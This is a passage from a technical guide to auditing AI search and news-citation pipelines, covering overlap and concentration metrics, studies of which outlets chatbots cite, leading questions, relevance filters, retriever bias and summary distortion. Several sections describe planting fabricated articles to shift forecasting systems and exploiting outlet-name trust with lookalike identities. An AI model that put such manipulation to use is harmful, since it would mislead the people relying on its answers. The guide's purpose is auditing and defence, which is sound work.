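Suppose two systems cite ten sources each and share one. Together they cite 19 distinct sources, so the index is 1/19, or about 5%. Someone could also describe this overlap as one source in ten, or 10%, so a report should state which calculation it uses. The index is strict, since even sharing seven sources out of ten gives only 7/13, or 54%.

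Low overlap between the sources two systems cite is hard to interpret without knowing how much each system's sources vary between runs. Minici and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Mini questions on ten topics, ten times each, and compared the links. The median Jaccard index between runs was 0.8, which for two lists of ten means about nine links in common. Overlap also depends on whether the auditor compares pages or outlets, because two systems that cite different Associated Press stories share an outlet but no pages.

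The Gini index measures how unevenly citations are spread over all the outlets a system cites. With n outlets, x citations to each and an average of x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini index runs from 0, when every outlet gets the same number of citations, towards 1, when one outlet gets nearly all of them. It can mislead because it covers only outlets that the system cited at least once. A system that cites two newspapers five times each has a Gini index of 0. If it also cites three other outlets once each, the index rises to 0.37, although its readers now see a wider range of sources. The Gini index is therefore best reported with the number of outlets cited.

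### The search query as the first editorial decision

The most detailed audit of what models search for is Miyazaki and Thompson's *Inside AI's election news diet* (2026), which covers the US midterm elections. They asked five AI models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days from October 17 to November 3. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five for each combination of model, race and day. The question was simple and open-ended, so each model had to select the information a voter would need.

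Miyazaki and Thompson call the path from question to answer the voter information funnel. Its steps are much like those of the pipeline, and it ends with the handful of pages that the model cites. They describe the choice of what to look up as the model's first editorial decision, and the models made it very differently:

- Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%.
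- GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls and concentrated on where the candidates stood.
- Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news outlets, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a government or campaign site. The most-used news outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls. Most pairs of models that got the same question on the same day shared less than 10% of their sources.

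That is far below the agreement Minici and colleagues measured between repeated runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The comparison is rough because their figure comes from one older model.

Claude may have cited news reports because it searched for polls, since a query about polls mostly brings up coverage of who is ahead. But the models also differ in their search engines and in how they pick pages from the results, which could also explain the citations. A builder can isolate the effect of the queries by running one model's queries through another model's retriever and seeing which sources come back. A model may also address a topic without searching for it, because it may already know, for example, a senator's position on abortion from training.

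The open-ended question probably made the models look more different than they would for many users. When a voter asks for the registration deadline in a particular state, a model has less to decide about what to search for. An audit should include both open-ended and specific questions.

### Which outlets get cited

Before the midterms, most audits looked at outlets, not queries. Minici and colleagues found that Google News showed an average of 19.8 outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini, though the difference for Gemini was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o-Mini spread its citations significantly more unevenly than Google News did. Telling the models that the reader was rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing, in all 16 combinations, did not significantly change the results.

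The conversations Yang studied, from March to May 2025, contained 366,087 citations to 83,533 websites. Only 9% of the citations were to news. The table shows the news citation results for the three companies whose models were included.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited news site | reuters.com, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | bbc.com, 3.2% |
| Share of the top 20 sites | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
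| Different news sites cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Citations to left-leaning sites | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Citations to right-leaning sites | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Perplexity had a higher Gini index than Google, even though its top twenty sites had a smaller share of its citations, because it cited hundreds of sites only once or twice. Models from the same company cited a very similar mix of outlets, scoring between 0.82 and 0.99 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58.

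Yang describes the political lean as a "pronounced liberal bias". Left-leaning sites outnumber right-leaning ones by a wide margin, but between 73% and 85% of the citations went to sites in the center. That same spring, Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude cited more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines, which any claim about a system's lean needs to specify. Yang placed each site on a scale according to which voters share its links on Twitter, while Minici and colleagues used a different rating and measured the distance from Google News. If Google News leans left, as earlier audits suggest, a system can be to the right of it and still cite mostly left-leaning and centrist sites.

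Neither audit shows that the models' answers leaned the same way as their sources. Many of the questions in Yang's data concerned technology, sports and entertainment, and a left-leaning newspaper's phone review is unlikely to be very political. A model can also cite a partisan outlet for an uncontested vote count. An auditor has to run an ablation to find out whether the sources changed a belief.

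The reverse mistake is just as easy to make with the tests of political even-handedness that AI laboratories run on their own models. If web search is off, such a test measures how a model answers from its training, not which sources it picks when search is on. An auditor should therefore check that setting before relying on the score.

User feedback probably won't correct a skewed selection either. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. Neither the political lean nor the quality of the cited outlets was significantly associated with the user's choice.

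Results like these go out of date quickly. In May 2025, Minici and colleagues found that Claude cited the largest share of government sites of the three models and that OpenAI's model cited the largest share of news. In the fall of 2026, Miyazaki and Thompson found nearly the opposite. The two studies used different questions as well as different models, so nobody can tell how much the systems had changed. But an auditor who had used the older results to predict what Claude would show voters would have been badly wrong. Auditors should always record the model version and the date, and should repeat the audit when either the model or the search component changes.

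### Blocking, paywalls and licenses

Some outlets are missing because the system could not or would not open their pages. Publishers can ask that crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, skip their sites, or they can put articles behind a paywall. They can also sell an AI company a license to use their work.

IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and analyzed more than 2,500 links. The BBC, the UK's most popular and most trusted news outlet, did not appear in any answer from ChatGPT or Gemini, but it appeared in 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of the AI Overviews. ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the Daily Mail in none.

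IPPR suggests that access partly explains which outlets get cited. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content. Blocking can't fully explain the pattern, because Perplexity still cited the BBC often after the BBC threatened it with legal action in 2025. Gemini never cited the BBC, but AI Overviews, also a Google product, cited it in about half of its answers. An audit of one product is therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same company.

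IPPR's sample of 100 queries supports its larger findings better than its smaller ones. The Guardian's 58% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, but it is still far ahead. The headline that ChatGPT draws more on the broadcaster GB News than on the BBC is based on about three answers.

Licensing may affect how high an outlet ranks as well as whether it appears. Minici and colleagues identified 68 outlets with public OpenAI partnerships. Compared with the other systems, GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher and gave them a larger share of its results. OpenAI may favor its partners, but it is also possible that its model has better access to their pages, or that OpenAI signed deals with outlets its search already favored. Comparing the same outlets before and after they signed would help separate these explanations.

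Paywalls made only a small difference to the content of answers. Bridgman and Owen chose 140 articles published by seven Canadian outlets in February 2026 and asked four models about their topics with web search on. The answers covered some of an article's distinctive reporting in 70% of cases for free outlets and 64% for paywalled ones. Usually the model could find the same story elsewhere, from a news agency, an aggregator or a competitor. In some cases it cited the paywalled page and reproduced long passages.

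This limits what an auditor can conclude from an outlet's absence, because its reporting may still reach the model through somebody else's rewrite, and the links won't show the original source. When asked a general question about the topic, the models linked to a Canadian news site in 29% to 69% of answers, depending on the model, but named the outlet that had published the article in only 1% to 16%. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, they named it in 74% to 97% of answers. Bridgman and Owen used a language model to help code these results, and relied mainly on Claude throughout the project, which was one of the systems they were auditing. They checked the work themselves, but an auditor in that position would do well to have people code a sample independently.

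Exclusive reporting is more likely to be missed, since there may be no free version of it. AI systems can also fail to find a page that is openly available. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked three AI systems about a German plant's groundwater permit, which the nonprofit newsroom CORRECTIV had investigated. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that they could not find the figures. Gemini 3 wrongly answered that the permit ran until 2040 and allowed 450,000 cubic meters a year. When the researchers supplied the article's URL, all three answered correctly that the permit ran until 2042 and allowed 1.3 million cubic meters a year.

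The same researchers tried a Facebook post and an article on the Chinese platform WeChat. Supplying the address didn't help, and in five of the six responses the system said it could not open the page. These few hand-picked cases can't show how often such failures happen, but the method is useful to any auditor. If an answer becomes correct once the system has the address, the search was at fault. If the answer is still wrong, the system either could not open the page or failed to extract the information from it.

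Official sources can disappear too. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that many of the broken links in chatbots' answers about elections pointed to government sources, at a time when the Trump administration had removed publications on election security. When trusted pages close or disappear, the pages that remain open gain influence, whatever their quality. These include partisan websites, which leading chatbots cite, according to a Politico magazine article quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

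### Leading questions

A user can also bias the search through the wording of a question, before the model writes any queries. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues took 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on contested issues, and worded them to imply an answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They put the questions to ordinary AI search engines and to deep research agents, which search in several rounds and write a long report with citations. A language model then labeled each statement in the answers as for, against or neutral towards the view the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

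By this measure, the deep research agents gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% (GPT-5) and 94.8% (Microsoft's Copilot) of the questions, with Gemini at 80.1%. GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements across the full question set, which also included expert questions, so length alone did not ensure that a report covered both sides. The researchers also show GPT-5 answering opposite versions of the same question, each time favoring the side the wording suggested.

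The measure has some weaknesses. An answer with only neutral statements counts as one-sided, which may inflate Copilot's figure, because only 13% of its statements were relevant to the question. An answer must also present both sides even where the evidence is lopsided, so the measure can reward false balance. Because the measure covers only finished answers, a system that searched for one side would get the same score as a system that read both sides and then dropped one.

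Hu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on AI Overviews and did not find the effect. They took 157 yes-or-no questions about baby care and pregnancy and wrote three versions of each. For example, they asked whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for them, and whether it is unsafe. For 118 of the questions, all three versions produced an AI Overview. People coded each of the resulting 354 answers as mainly positive, mainly negative or neutral. The tone of the question had no statistically significant association with the tone of the answer (p = 0.08).

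A p-value of 0.08 doesn't rule out a modest effect. The wording also made some difference to whether Google showed an AI Overview, which appeared for 76% of the positive versions and 87% of the negative versions. The types of website Google cited were associated with the kind of question, such as "how to" or "why", but not with its tone.

The two studies' results probably differ because they tested different things. Asking whether juice is unsafe for infants leaves both answers open, while asking why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels assumes that it can't. Medical advice on infants may also be more settled than the topics on ProCon. Google might have safeguards for health questions that the other systems lack.

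An auditor can find out which step introduces bias by writing three versions of each question, one neutral and one leading in each direction, and logging the queries and sources for each. Suppose every run returns ten sources. If repeated runs of one version share nine of them (a Jaccard index of 82%) but the two leading versions share only three (18%), the wording changed what the system found. If the leading versions retrieve nearly the same sources but get opposite answers, the bias came from a later step.

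## Testing the ranking, the relevance filter and the pull of outlet names

The retriever and the relevance filter produce scores that a builder can log. But the scores measure how well each document fits the question, and documents that fit well can still mislead as a set. The result can also depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text and which outlet's name is attached to it.

### How a retriever scores documents

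To compare two embeddings, a retriever usually treats these lists of numbers as vectors and calculates their cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so a document can't score higher just because its vector is longer. The score lies between −1 and 1.

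Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with a clear meaning on its own, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a company asks whether dockworkers at its port will strike by the end of March, and the query becomes (4, 3, 0). A newspaper column warning of a strike becomes (3, 4, 0), and a table showing how past contract talks ended becomes (3, 0, 4). All three vectors have a length of 5. The column scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the table scores 12/25 = 0.48. If the retriever returns twenty documents and twenty others score above 0.48, it leaves out the table.

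The retriever calculates the document vectors in advance, which makes it fast enough to search millions of articles, but it never processes the question and the document together. "Dockworkers will strike" and "dockworkers will not strike" concern the same people and event, so their vectors can be very close. The similarity score is therefore a poor guide to which answer a document supports.

### Six articles and a cut-off

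The relevance filter does read the question and the document together. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) built forecasting systems that retrieve the top twenty articles by cosine similarity. A language model then rates each article from 1 to 6, and the systems keep those rated at least 4, or at least 5 in a stricter version. Here is how a filter with a cut-off of 4 might treat six invented articles on the port question.

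| Article | Rating | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The union tells its members to prepare for a strike | 6 | Direct news about the event |
| A columnist explains why the talks could collapse | 5 | Discusses the exact question |
| Retailers order early in case of a strike | 5 | Evidence of what businesses expect |
| An economist estimates what a strike would cost | 4 | On the topic, but not on the chances |
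| The old contract ran out on Friday, and crews unloaded ships as usual all weekend | 3 | No mention of a strike or of March |
| A table of 60 past contract talks at the country's ports, 6 of which ended in strikes | 2 | No mention of this port |

Every rating is defensible, but the filter kept four articles about a possible strike and dropped the only two that give a reason to doubt it will happen.

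Suppose that coverage like the four remaining articles appears before 90% of strikes and 60% of settlements, for a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and that a quiet weekend after the contract runs out is half as likely before a strike as before a settlement. The table of past talks gives a base rate of 10% for strikes. Someone without the table has to guess, and might guess 30%. The right estimate then depends on which articles got through.

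| Articles in the context | Estimated chance of a strike |
|---|---|
| The four that passed the filter | 39% |
| Those four and the weekend report | 24% |
| Those four and the table of past talks | 14% |
| All six | 8% |

The table of past talks got the lowest rating but makes the biggest difference. Lowering the cut-off to 3 would let in the weekend report but still exclude the table.

A relevant article can still be weak evidence or unreliable. The economist's article is relevant but should hardly change the estimate, because a strike would cost about the same whether it was likely or not. An invented report that the talks had collapsed would deserve a relevance score of 6, and Lu and Zhang's filter gave the fabricated articles they planted an average of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones.

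One way an auditor can check a filter for this kind of distortion is to have people label each retrieved document, without seeing its rating, as pointing towards the event, away from it, or neither. The auditor then compares how often each kind passes. In the port example, all four articles about a possible strike passed and neither of the reassuring ones did. That means little for one question, but the same gap over several hundred questions would be strong evidence that the filter is biased.

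The other check is an ablation, in which the auditor takes a random sample of rejected documents, puts them back into the context one at a time, and asks the model for its probability again each time. If the probability often changes a lot, the filter is discarding evidence that matters. If it changes mostly in one direction, the filter is also biasing the answers.

### Why retrievers can prefer machine-written text

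Some retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with machine-written counterparts. They scored the top five results for each query from −1 (all machine-written) to 1 (all human-written), giving higher ranks more weight. For scale, a list that alternates between the two, starting with a machine-written passage, would score −0.28.

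The five retrievers trained on large sets of relevance labels favored machine-written text on all 14 collections, with scores from −0.01 to −0.34, although some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Results for the eight general-purpose and unsupervised retrievers were mixed, and several mostly favored human-written text.

Huang and colleagues then trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with labeled passages. The retrievers favored machine-written text in 16 of the 42 combinations of retriever and collection before this training, and in 38 afterwards. Since the underlying models were the same, the training must have caused the change.

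This happens because of how the retriever is trained. Each training example contains a query, a passage that somebody marked as relevant, and one or more passages treated as irrelevant. Training raises the score of the relevant passage and lowers the scores of the rest. The retriever is supposed to learn what the query and the relevant passage have in common, but it can use any difference that helps it tell the relevant passage from the others.

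In MS MARCO, the relevant passages also differ from the rest in style, with wording that is more predictable to a language model and vocabulary that is slightly more specific. Machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward this style will do better on its training examples, but will later score machine-written text higher for reasons unrelated to the query.

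These two features alone explain only a little of the effect. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between predictability and score was only about 0.02 to 0.03. A comparison of vectors gives better support. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the vectors of relevant and irrelevant passages, and between those of machine-written and human-written passages. The two differences pointed in far more similar directions than random vectors would. Huang and colleagues call relevance training a plausible contributor to the preference, but not its only cause.

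They also tried two ways of reducing it. The first takes all the irrelevant examples from passages that somebody marked as relevant to other queries. Both sides of the comparison then have the same style, so the retriever can't use style as a shortcut. This brought the average score to −0.023, compared with −0.097 under the standard method, which adds a hard example from the full collection for each query. But the retriever also became less accurate at finding relevant passages, probably because it was trained without those hard examples, which help it learn to make fine distinctions.

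The second needs no retraining. It uses pairs of machine-written and human-written passages to estimate the direction n in which machine-written text differs, and removes that part of each document's vector v:

v′ = v − (v · n) n

Here n has length 1. Huang and colleagues estimated n from 1,100 pairs, none from the collection they were testing. On five collections, the preference fell to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the retriever. It also fell in 23 of 25 cases when a different language model had written the passages, so the correction isn't specific to one model's style.

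A builder can run a small version of this test on any retriever by having a language model rewrite a hundred documents without changing the facts, then counting how often the rewritten version ranks above the original. Someone should check that the rewrites kept the facts and aren't much shorter than the originals.

### Machine-written pages in AI search

Such a preference matters only if the pool contains machine-written pages, and the web now contains many of them. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. They extracted the text of 19,154 of these pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4%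 for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The 16% figure is probably too low. Pangram made no errors on 400 test texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. ChatGPT's rate may also be too low because it matches a calculation that includes the pages the researchers couldn't read.

All four products answered the same questions, yet Copilot's rate of machine-written pages was nearly four times ChatGPT's. The mix of pages available on the web can't by itself explain a gap that large, so differences in how the products search and select pages probably contribute to it. The audit doesn't show that the products select machine-written pages disproportionately, because it doesn't establish what share of the available pages on the same topics were machine-written. If that share was 16%, the products selected them in proportion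 to their availability.

A machine-written page may be wrong, but the greater risk for a pipeline is that a language model has rewritten one report for ten websites, making it look like ten independent reports.

### How outlet names affect a model's choices

Search results usually name an outlet, and a model may have learned that outlet's reputation in training. Source preference is a model's tendency to favor information because of the outlet it is attributed to. Khan, Amani and colleagues measured it in twelve language models from several developers, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). All twelve are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

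The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same content, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked models which story had the higher journalistic standards. They varied the order and repeated the comparison for all pairs of outlets. Several models consistently favored some outlets over others, whereas a model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about half the time. The models also showed preferences when comparing research papers and online shops, but their preferences were strongest for news.

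The larger models had stronger preferences and largely agreed on which outlets were better. Khan and colleagues suggest they agreed because they learned from much of the same web text. Later training also matters, since two models built from the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences. Simple word association doesn't explain the rankings. In common training data, Fox News appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" more often than CNN or the BBC does, but the models ranked it lower.

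Asking a model which outlets it prefers is a poor substitute for this test. Khan and colleagues also asked the models to compare outlets with no stories attached. For some models and types of source, the stated ranking was close to the one implied by the models' choices, but for others it was far off. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favor news sources with fewer followers on X, yet it tended to choose stories from sources with more.

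Some of the preferences are sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other preferences depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when the researchers gave its name, and 53% when they gave its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by inventing an identity that resembles a trusted one.

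#### Real articles from AllSides

Identical stories are rare outside experiments, so Khan and colleagues also used real news articles from AllSides, a website that presents left, center and right coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model received three articles and had to choose one. The researchers ran the test with outlet names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles.

Showing the outlet names changed the models' choices substantially, and swapping the names changed them again. Most models favored articles labeled with left-leaning or centrist outlets, and they would choose a right-leaning article if it had one of those labels. Even when the names were hidden, the models were less likely to choose right-leaning articles, so the text also had some effect. An auditor who looked only at which outlets a model chose could mistake a preference for certain names for a preference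 for certain political views.

The researchers then told the models not to favor any news source. This did little to reduce the preference and sometimes made it stronger. Prompts did work when they gave a model something specific to look for. In an experiment with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time, which rose to 70% when it was told to prioritize price. A model may be better able to apply a criterion it can check in the text than to ignore an association it learned in training.

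Preferring one source over another can be reasonable. If two texts are identical and the question is about journalistic standards, the outlet's record is the only evidence left. A careful reader would also give more weight to a report from an outlet that is usually right. The preference becomes a problem when it outweighs real differences between the articles, or when the outlet's reputation has nothing to do with its accuracy on the question. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they studied are desirable.

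### Swapping labels to measure the effect

A builder can run the same kind of test on a working system, using pairs of articles about the same events from two outlets, A and B. The builder shows the system each pair four times, with correct and swapped outlet names in both article orders, without changing the text. Here are invented results for 100 pairs, where X is the article outlet A actually published and Y is the one from outlet B.

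| Shown first | Shown second | Times the system chose the first |
|---|---|---|
| X, labeled A | Y, labeled B | 80 |
| Y, labeled B | X, labeled A | 40 |
| X, labeled B | Y, labeled A | 50 |
| Y, labeled A | X, labeled B | 70 |

The system chose the article labeled A in 80 + 60 + 50 + 70 = 260 of 400 cases, or 65%. It chose the first article in 60% of cases and text X in 55%. The outlet name therefore had the largest effect, followed by position and then text. An auditor who ran only the first row would have seen the system choose the article labeled A 80% of the time, but could not have separated the three effects.

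The four results for a pair are not independent, so the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between the 100 events, not by treating the 400 choices as independent. The test should also use the system's real prompt and show the outlets as the system normally sees them, by name or web address. Adding a version with no outlet names shows which text the system prefers without them.

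If a relevance filter rates articles one at a time, the auditor can change the outlet name on a single article and compare the ratings. The number of articles that cross the cut-off is the useful measure, because with a cut-off of 4, a change from 3 to 4 lets the model see the article, while a change from 5 to 6 has no effect.

### Why the same labels may not change a forecast

By contrast, Lu and Zhang found that outlet names made little difference in a forecasting system. The articles they planted moved its probabilities by about 21 percentage points whether the labels named major news agencies, obscure websites or the outlets most common in the collection.

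A difference between models can't be the reason, because Lu and Zhang's forecaster ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models in which Khan and colleagues found stronger source preferences.

The tasks were different, though. When a model must choose between two equally good articles, even a slight preference for one outlet's name can decide the choice every time. A forecaster can use every article it has, so a slight preference might change its probability by less than a percentage point. Lu and Zhang's forecaster also worked from bullet-point summaries, which may have left out the outlet's name or made it less noticeable. These explanations are inferences from comparing the two studies, neither of which tested them.

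Other evidence fits the idea that outlet names matter most when sources conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models two conflicting pieces of information, each attributed to a different type of source. The models favored governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also favored information with a named source over information without one. A forecaster might therefore start to rely on outlet names if its articles contradicted each other.

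An auditor could separate these explanations by giving one model the same articles as full text and as summaries, each with and without outlet names. If the names change the probability only with the full text, the summaries were hiding them. If the names never change the probability but do change which article the model chooses, the task is the more likely explanation.

A forecaster that ignores outlet names isn't safer, because it will give an unknown website as much weight as a news agency. A more capable model doesn't necessarily solve this either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that fabricated articles with no real outlet's name on them still changed the forecasts of frontier models. When asked to check whether articles were real, the models also flagged nearly half of the genuine news as fabricated.

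### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Some political groups run websites with names that sound like local newspapers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often chatbots cite such sites, and its analysts published the results in Politico on September 25, 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site. Only one answer noted that a site it cited was partisan.

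American Independent Media, for example, runs the Alaska Independent. The site has no connection with the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet that reported on who was behind it. The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. Readers can't tell this from the names alone. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok, with Copilot and Perplexity at 54.2%, Claude at 50%, Gemini at 41.7% and Meta AI at 37.5%. These figures are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would give each rate a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points. ChatGPT's rate was clearly higher than Grok's, but the order of the chatbots in between could easily be due to chance. Because NewsGuard built the questions around particular sites, the overall rate doesn't show how often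 an ordinary question about the election would lead to one of them.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the gap may reflect what was available. Finding out whether the names made a difference would require a label-swap test, with the same articles shown under a lookalike name, an openly partisan name and the name of a real local newspaper.

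NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Novaknown also points out that Politico did not independently replicate the audit. However, anyone with the questions and the list of sites could repeat the test, since it is easy to check whether an answer cites a given site. Classifying sites as partisan takes more judgment, and ownership records like those for the two Alaska sites are better evidence of partisanship than a rating.

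## Checking what a summary drops, stresses and overstates

The articles that pass the relevance filter usually reach the model as summaries, which can mislead without containing an error. Here is an invented news report and a summary of it.

> A city closed its main street to cars for a six-month trial. Buses ran 8% faster than before. The city's engineers said the closure had probably caused the improvement, although roadworks nearby ended in the same week. Takings rose at 31 of the 50 shops surveyed and fell at the other 19. Two shop owners complained about deliveries. The council will vote in May on extending the trial.

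> Shop owners have slammed a city's car ban, and takings fell at 19 shops. The closure made buses 8% faster. The council votes in May.

Nothing in the summary contradicts the report, but the summary changes it in four ways.

| Change | In the report | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Takings rose at 31 shops and fell at 19 | Takings fell at 19 shops |
| Emphasis | Two complaints, near the end | The complaints come first |
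| Tone | Owners "complained about deliveries" | Owners "slammed" a "car ban" |
| Lost hedging | The closure "probably" made buses faster | The closure made buses faster |

Omitting the 31 shops makes the trial look less successful to someone forecasting the council's vote, while omitting "probably" makes it look more successful. These effects could nearly cancel out in a single score for overall slant, so an auditor should measure the four changes separately.

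### How evenly an answer uses its sources

When a system combines several documents, it can drop or stress whole sources as well as single facts. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, Google's AI Overviews, and Perplexity's search running a Grok model.

For a subset of 1,100 queries, they split each answer into single factual statements and cut every cited page they could open into passages of about 100 words. A smaller language model then estimated the probability that each passage supported each statement. A page's score for a statement was the highest probability among its passages. The average of these scores over all the statements in an answer was the page's source coverage, a measure of how far the page supports the answer's claims.

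Their Equal Coverage score measures how unevenly an answer draws on its sources. If an answer cites K sources with coverage p₁ to p_K and an average of p̄, the score is

EC = (1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − p̄|

Suppose an answer covers three sources at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, and the distances from it are 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The score is the average of those distances, 0.6/3 = 0.2. Lower scores mean more even coverage, and zero means perfectly even coverage. But an answer that covers each source at only 0.1 would also score zero.

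A bigger limitation for an auditor is that the calculation starts from the statements in the answer, so it does not count facts the answer left out. The summary of the street closure would get a perfect Equal Coverage score because it has only one source, and omitting the 31 shops would not affect its source coverage either.

The average scores were close, at 0.164 for GPT-4o-mini with search, 0.177 for AI Overviews and 0.178 for Perplexity. The difference between GPT-4o-mini with search and AI Overviews was no longer significant on the 338 queries where both had a valid score.

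Coverage Parity measures whether a system consistently uses some kinds of source more or less than the others it cites. The researchers subtracted each answer's average coverage from the coverage of each source in it, then averaged the differences over all sources of the same kind to get one gap per kind. The Coverage Parity score is the average size of these gaps, ignoring their signs. The gaps themselves are more informative, and the table gives them in percentage points.

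| Kind of source | GPT-4o-mini with search | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 | +9.6 |
| Social media and forums | too few | −22.1 | too few |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 | −10.1 |
| Under 200 words | −13.4 | −17.7 | −14.4 |
| Cited first | +1.5 | +3.2 | +12.8 |

Sources in AI Overviews had an average coverage of about 0.45, so a forum thread among them would typically score about 0.23. A Reddit link under an Overview can therefore make forum users' contribution look larger than it was. These systems cited Wikipedia more often than any other site, and they also used it more heavily than their other sources. The method doesn't judge whether a source was good, relevant or redundant, so these results don't show that the threads deserved more weight.

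The gap for short pages depends partly on how the passages in a page are scored. Taking the best passage from each page favors long pages, which have more chances to match a statement. If every passage had a 10% chance of matching by luck, a page with two passages would match 19% of the time and a page with twenty would match 88% of the time. When Huang and colleagues averaged over passages instead, on a smaller sample, the gap for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from −21.7 points to −1.1, and for the other two systems it became slightly positive. Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short, so the scoring method may also account for some of the gaps for those sources.

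The advantage of first-cited sources is also ambiguous. A system may rely too heavily on whichever source comes first, or it may list the page it used most as its first citation.

Where a fact appears in a document can also affect whether a summary keeps it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They split each text into thirds and compared the embedding of each third with that of the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the summary's similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. The models, which included GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B, are old now. A good summary might also favor the first third, since writers often put the main point first. An auditor can test whether position itself matters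 by moving one fact to the start, middle and end of the same article and counting how often the summary keeps it.

### Which voices survive on Reddit

A summary of an online discussion leaves out most of the people who took part. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a feature that searches Reddit and writes one answer from its users' comments. They turned posts from 20 advice communities into 10,000 questions, asked each one three times, and collected the 14.68 million comments in the threads the system retrieved.

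The system favored comments that were already prominent. The median comment it used had a higher vote score than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it passed over. It also favored early comments. Those it used were posted a median of 1.2 hours after the question, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those used in the answers. Votes are much better evidence of what Reddit's users think than of whether a contract is enforceable.

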